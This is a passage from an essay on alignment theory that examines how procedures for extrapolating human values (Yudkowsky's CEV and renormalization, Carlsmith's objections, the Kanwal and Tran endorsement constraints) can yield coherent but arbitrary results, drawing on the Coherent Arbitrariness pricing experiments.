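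A designer could do the same with admissible procedures, and would also have to decide which ones are reasonable. But a statistical analysis doesn't change the data, whereas extrapolation can change the values of the people in the model, as turning on the light changes the chameleon. Statisticians also usually assume that their different results estimate one real effect. If reflection determines people's values instead of revealing them, different extrapolations may not estimate anything.

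### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Research on prices suggests that when a designer runs only one procedure, the consistency of its answers is a poor reason to trust them. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple experiences. In one, business students considered products worth from $10 to $100, such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. The researchers asked each student whether they would buy each product at a price made from the last two digits of their Social Security number, so a number ending in 12 gave a price of $12. The students then said how much they would pay.

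The meaningless number affected their answers. According to a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students with numbers in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, while those with numbers in the highest fifth priced it at $27.91.

Yet each person's prices were consistent with one another. According to Ariely and colleagues, people scale their later valuations appropriately after the first. Someone who offers $9 for an ordinary bottle might offer $12 for a better one, while someone who starts at $28 might offer $37. An economist who looked at either person's prices alone could easily think they came from stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues call this an "illusion of order". They found that it was not a rational response to information and did not decrease as people gained experience with a product. Market forces did not necessarily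 reduce it either.

These results fit the row in which only the procedure matters. Social Security numbers have nothing to do with a taste for wine, so students with high and low numbers should have had similar tastes, and the threefold difference in price was an artifact. But if people prefer the better bottle whatever number they see first, that preference is a fact about them. A single set of answers can contain both artifacts and facts about people, so a designer should test each feature of an output separately.

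In an extrapolation, the first question that simulated people settle might work like the first price. Suppose they start by deciding how much a pig's suffering matters compared with a person's, and settle on a tenth because of the example they happened to discuss. They might then work out sensible figures for chickens and fish in proportion to the pig's. Their views would be coherent, so procedures that reward coherence would rate them highly, but all the figures would depend on that example. Starting with a different example would reveal this, but checking the figures against one another would not.

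The experiments show that consistent answers can rest on an arbitrary starting point, but it is uncertain how often people's values do. In a 2014 study, the economists Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments and found a weaker effect. People may also be easier to influence about the price of wine than about long-held values. Few people, for example, would change their minds about torture because of the digits on an identity card.

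### Letting people choose the procedure

If the designer has no good reason to prefer P to Q, perhaps the people could choose. Yudkowsky called CEV's ability to rewrite itself this way renormalization. The first procedure would find out how people would want to be extrapolated, or more broadly what code they would want the machine to run, and their answer would replace that procedure. The programmers would still have to supply an initial version because, as he wrote, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". But since it would be replaced, it would need to be only satisfactory, not perfect.

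Whether the first version matters then depends on how people's preferences about procedures change. Suppose a procedure has one setting, from 0 to 100, for how much weight to give simple moral principles. If people extrapolated with any given setting would choose a new one halfway between that setting and 60, the settings approach 60 wherever the programmers start, like the views in the earlier halving example, so the programmers' choice makes no difference in the end.

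But suppose that being extrapolated with a certain weight makes people approve of that weight. People would then keep whatever weight the programmers chose, so renormalization would change nothing, and every setting from 0 to 100 would appear to have their support.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith raises several objections to letting people choose how to reflect. People may be torn about how to do it, and their preferences about procedures may depend on trivial things. If Bob designed a parliament to represent his different moral views, his design might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he read certain books. Asking Bob which of these situations best represents him may not help, because his answer could also depend on his breakfast.

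Even if Bob's preferences were clear, Carlsmith doubts that Bob's preferences about procedures should overrule all his others. Suppose Bob likes a certain way of reflecting until he learns that it would make him abandon a value he cherishes. He might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with that way of reflecting. But if his present approval is what makes a procedure right, he can't be mistaken about whether it is right.

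Some people would also choose a procedure that fixed their current views before they had learned much. The natural reply, that they would not choose it if they had thought more, appeals to their idealized preferences about procedures, and working those out requires a procedure for idealizing. Voting on how to vote is circular in the same way. Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in 2004, when he wrote that people can't ask their volitions for an answer if that is the only way of answering they know.

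Requiring only that people who have gone through a procedure would choose it again doesn't escape the circle, because several procedures could pass and the requirement can't show which is right. Carlsmith writes that "Self-ratification is too cheap", as his example of brainwashing that seems like enlightenment showed. In the example where people come to approve of whatever weight the programmers chose, every setting passes. The requirement can still help rule procedures out. If people look back on a procedure and say that it misled them, its designer has a serious problem.

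Yudkowsky also suggests a way of choosing that doesn't depend on anyone's approval afterward. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who is writing the same kind of program and whom they consider deeply wrong, and then follow that advice themselves. The American would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole world.

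This is a real reason to prefer some procedures, because people who want opposite outcomes could accept it, but it leaves many details open. Yudkowsky expects that the al-Qaeda programmers would also want extrapolation to go far enough for everyone to accept Islam, so they would choose how far to extrapolate based on where they thought it would lead. He said he did not know whether careful projects with different values would find anything left to fight over.

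### Judging a path from its final values

A proposal from 2026 judges paths instead of choosing a procedure in advance. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the observation that AI systems which interact with people inevitably influence what they want. They therefore propose limits on that influence. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, judges a whole path by the preferences the person has at the end of it:

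D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the path, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D measures how much the person then wishes the path had been different. The AI may follow a path only if D is at most ε, a small tolerance.

The rule would exclude some bad paths. An app that satisfied someone's wish for entertainment every evening for five years would fail if the person ended up regretting the time. But the rule alone doesn't avoid Carlsmith's objection, because a path can change the values the person will use to judge it. He gives the example of machines that produce intense bliss. Suppose people who use them come to see time in the machine as the highest good. Someone who now cares more about friendship and achievement might end up delighted to have entered one, and might have been equally content never to have tried it. Both paths would pass, so the rule would not tell us whether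 the person values bliss more than friendship.

The verdict also depends on when someone asks. A person who is grateful after one year in the machine might regret it after ten. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their rule depends on the choice of T, and mention that it could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. That would catch some regrets, but it would miss a change that people never regret.

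They also propose that an AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, and that it should not move those preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone. These rules don't depend on final approval, so they could exclude brainwashing that its victims welcome. But the second rule requires a baseline path to compare with. Suppose one path takes a person's view to 20 and another takes it to 80, and the AI may leave people at most 25 points from the baseline. If the baseline is what the person would have reached alone, and that is 30, only the path to 20 is allowed. If the baseline is what the person would have reached with a human tutor, and that is 70, only the path to 80 is allowed.

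Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when people are already heading toward addiction, discrimination or violence. They say that once preferences can change, the right behavior for an AI is underdetermined unless someone decides which changes count as improvements. They discuss an earlier criterion by Carroll and colleagues that tries to avoid this decision by allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person might have. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, and it may be one of the few policies that do in practice.

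Judging a path by the values people held at its start would avoid relying on values that the path itself created. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But he wondered whether people in the past should be able to veto the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. With a veto, they would have blocked changes that most people now consider progress.

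Wright's account may explain why a neutral judge is hard to find. He argues that if there is no independent moral truth, people can speak of moral progress only from within a moral point of view, and must judge any improvement in their moral sensibilities by the standards of those same sensibilities. He still thinks people could gradually move toward agreement, but he says that showing such a movement exists would take a lot of work.

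Asking people to approve each small change before it happens lets their present values influence what follows without blocking all of it. But this may not determine where people end up. Suppose their views start at 50 and they would approve any change of up to five points in either direction. Six approved steps could take them to 20, and six others could take them to 80. They would have agreed to every step on either route, so the designer could not use their agreement to decide which route to offer.
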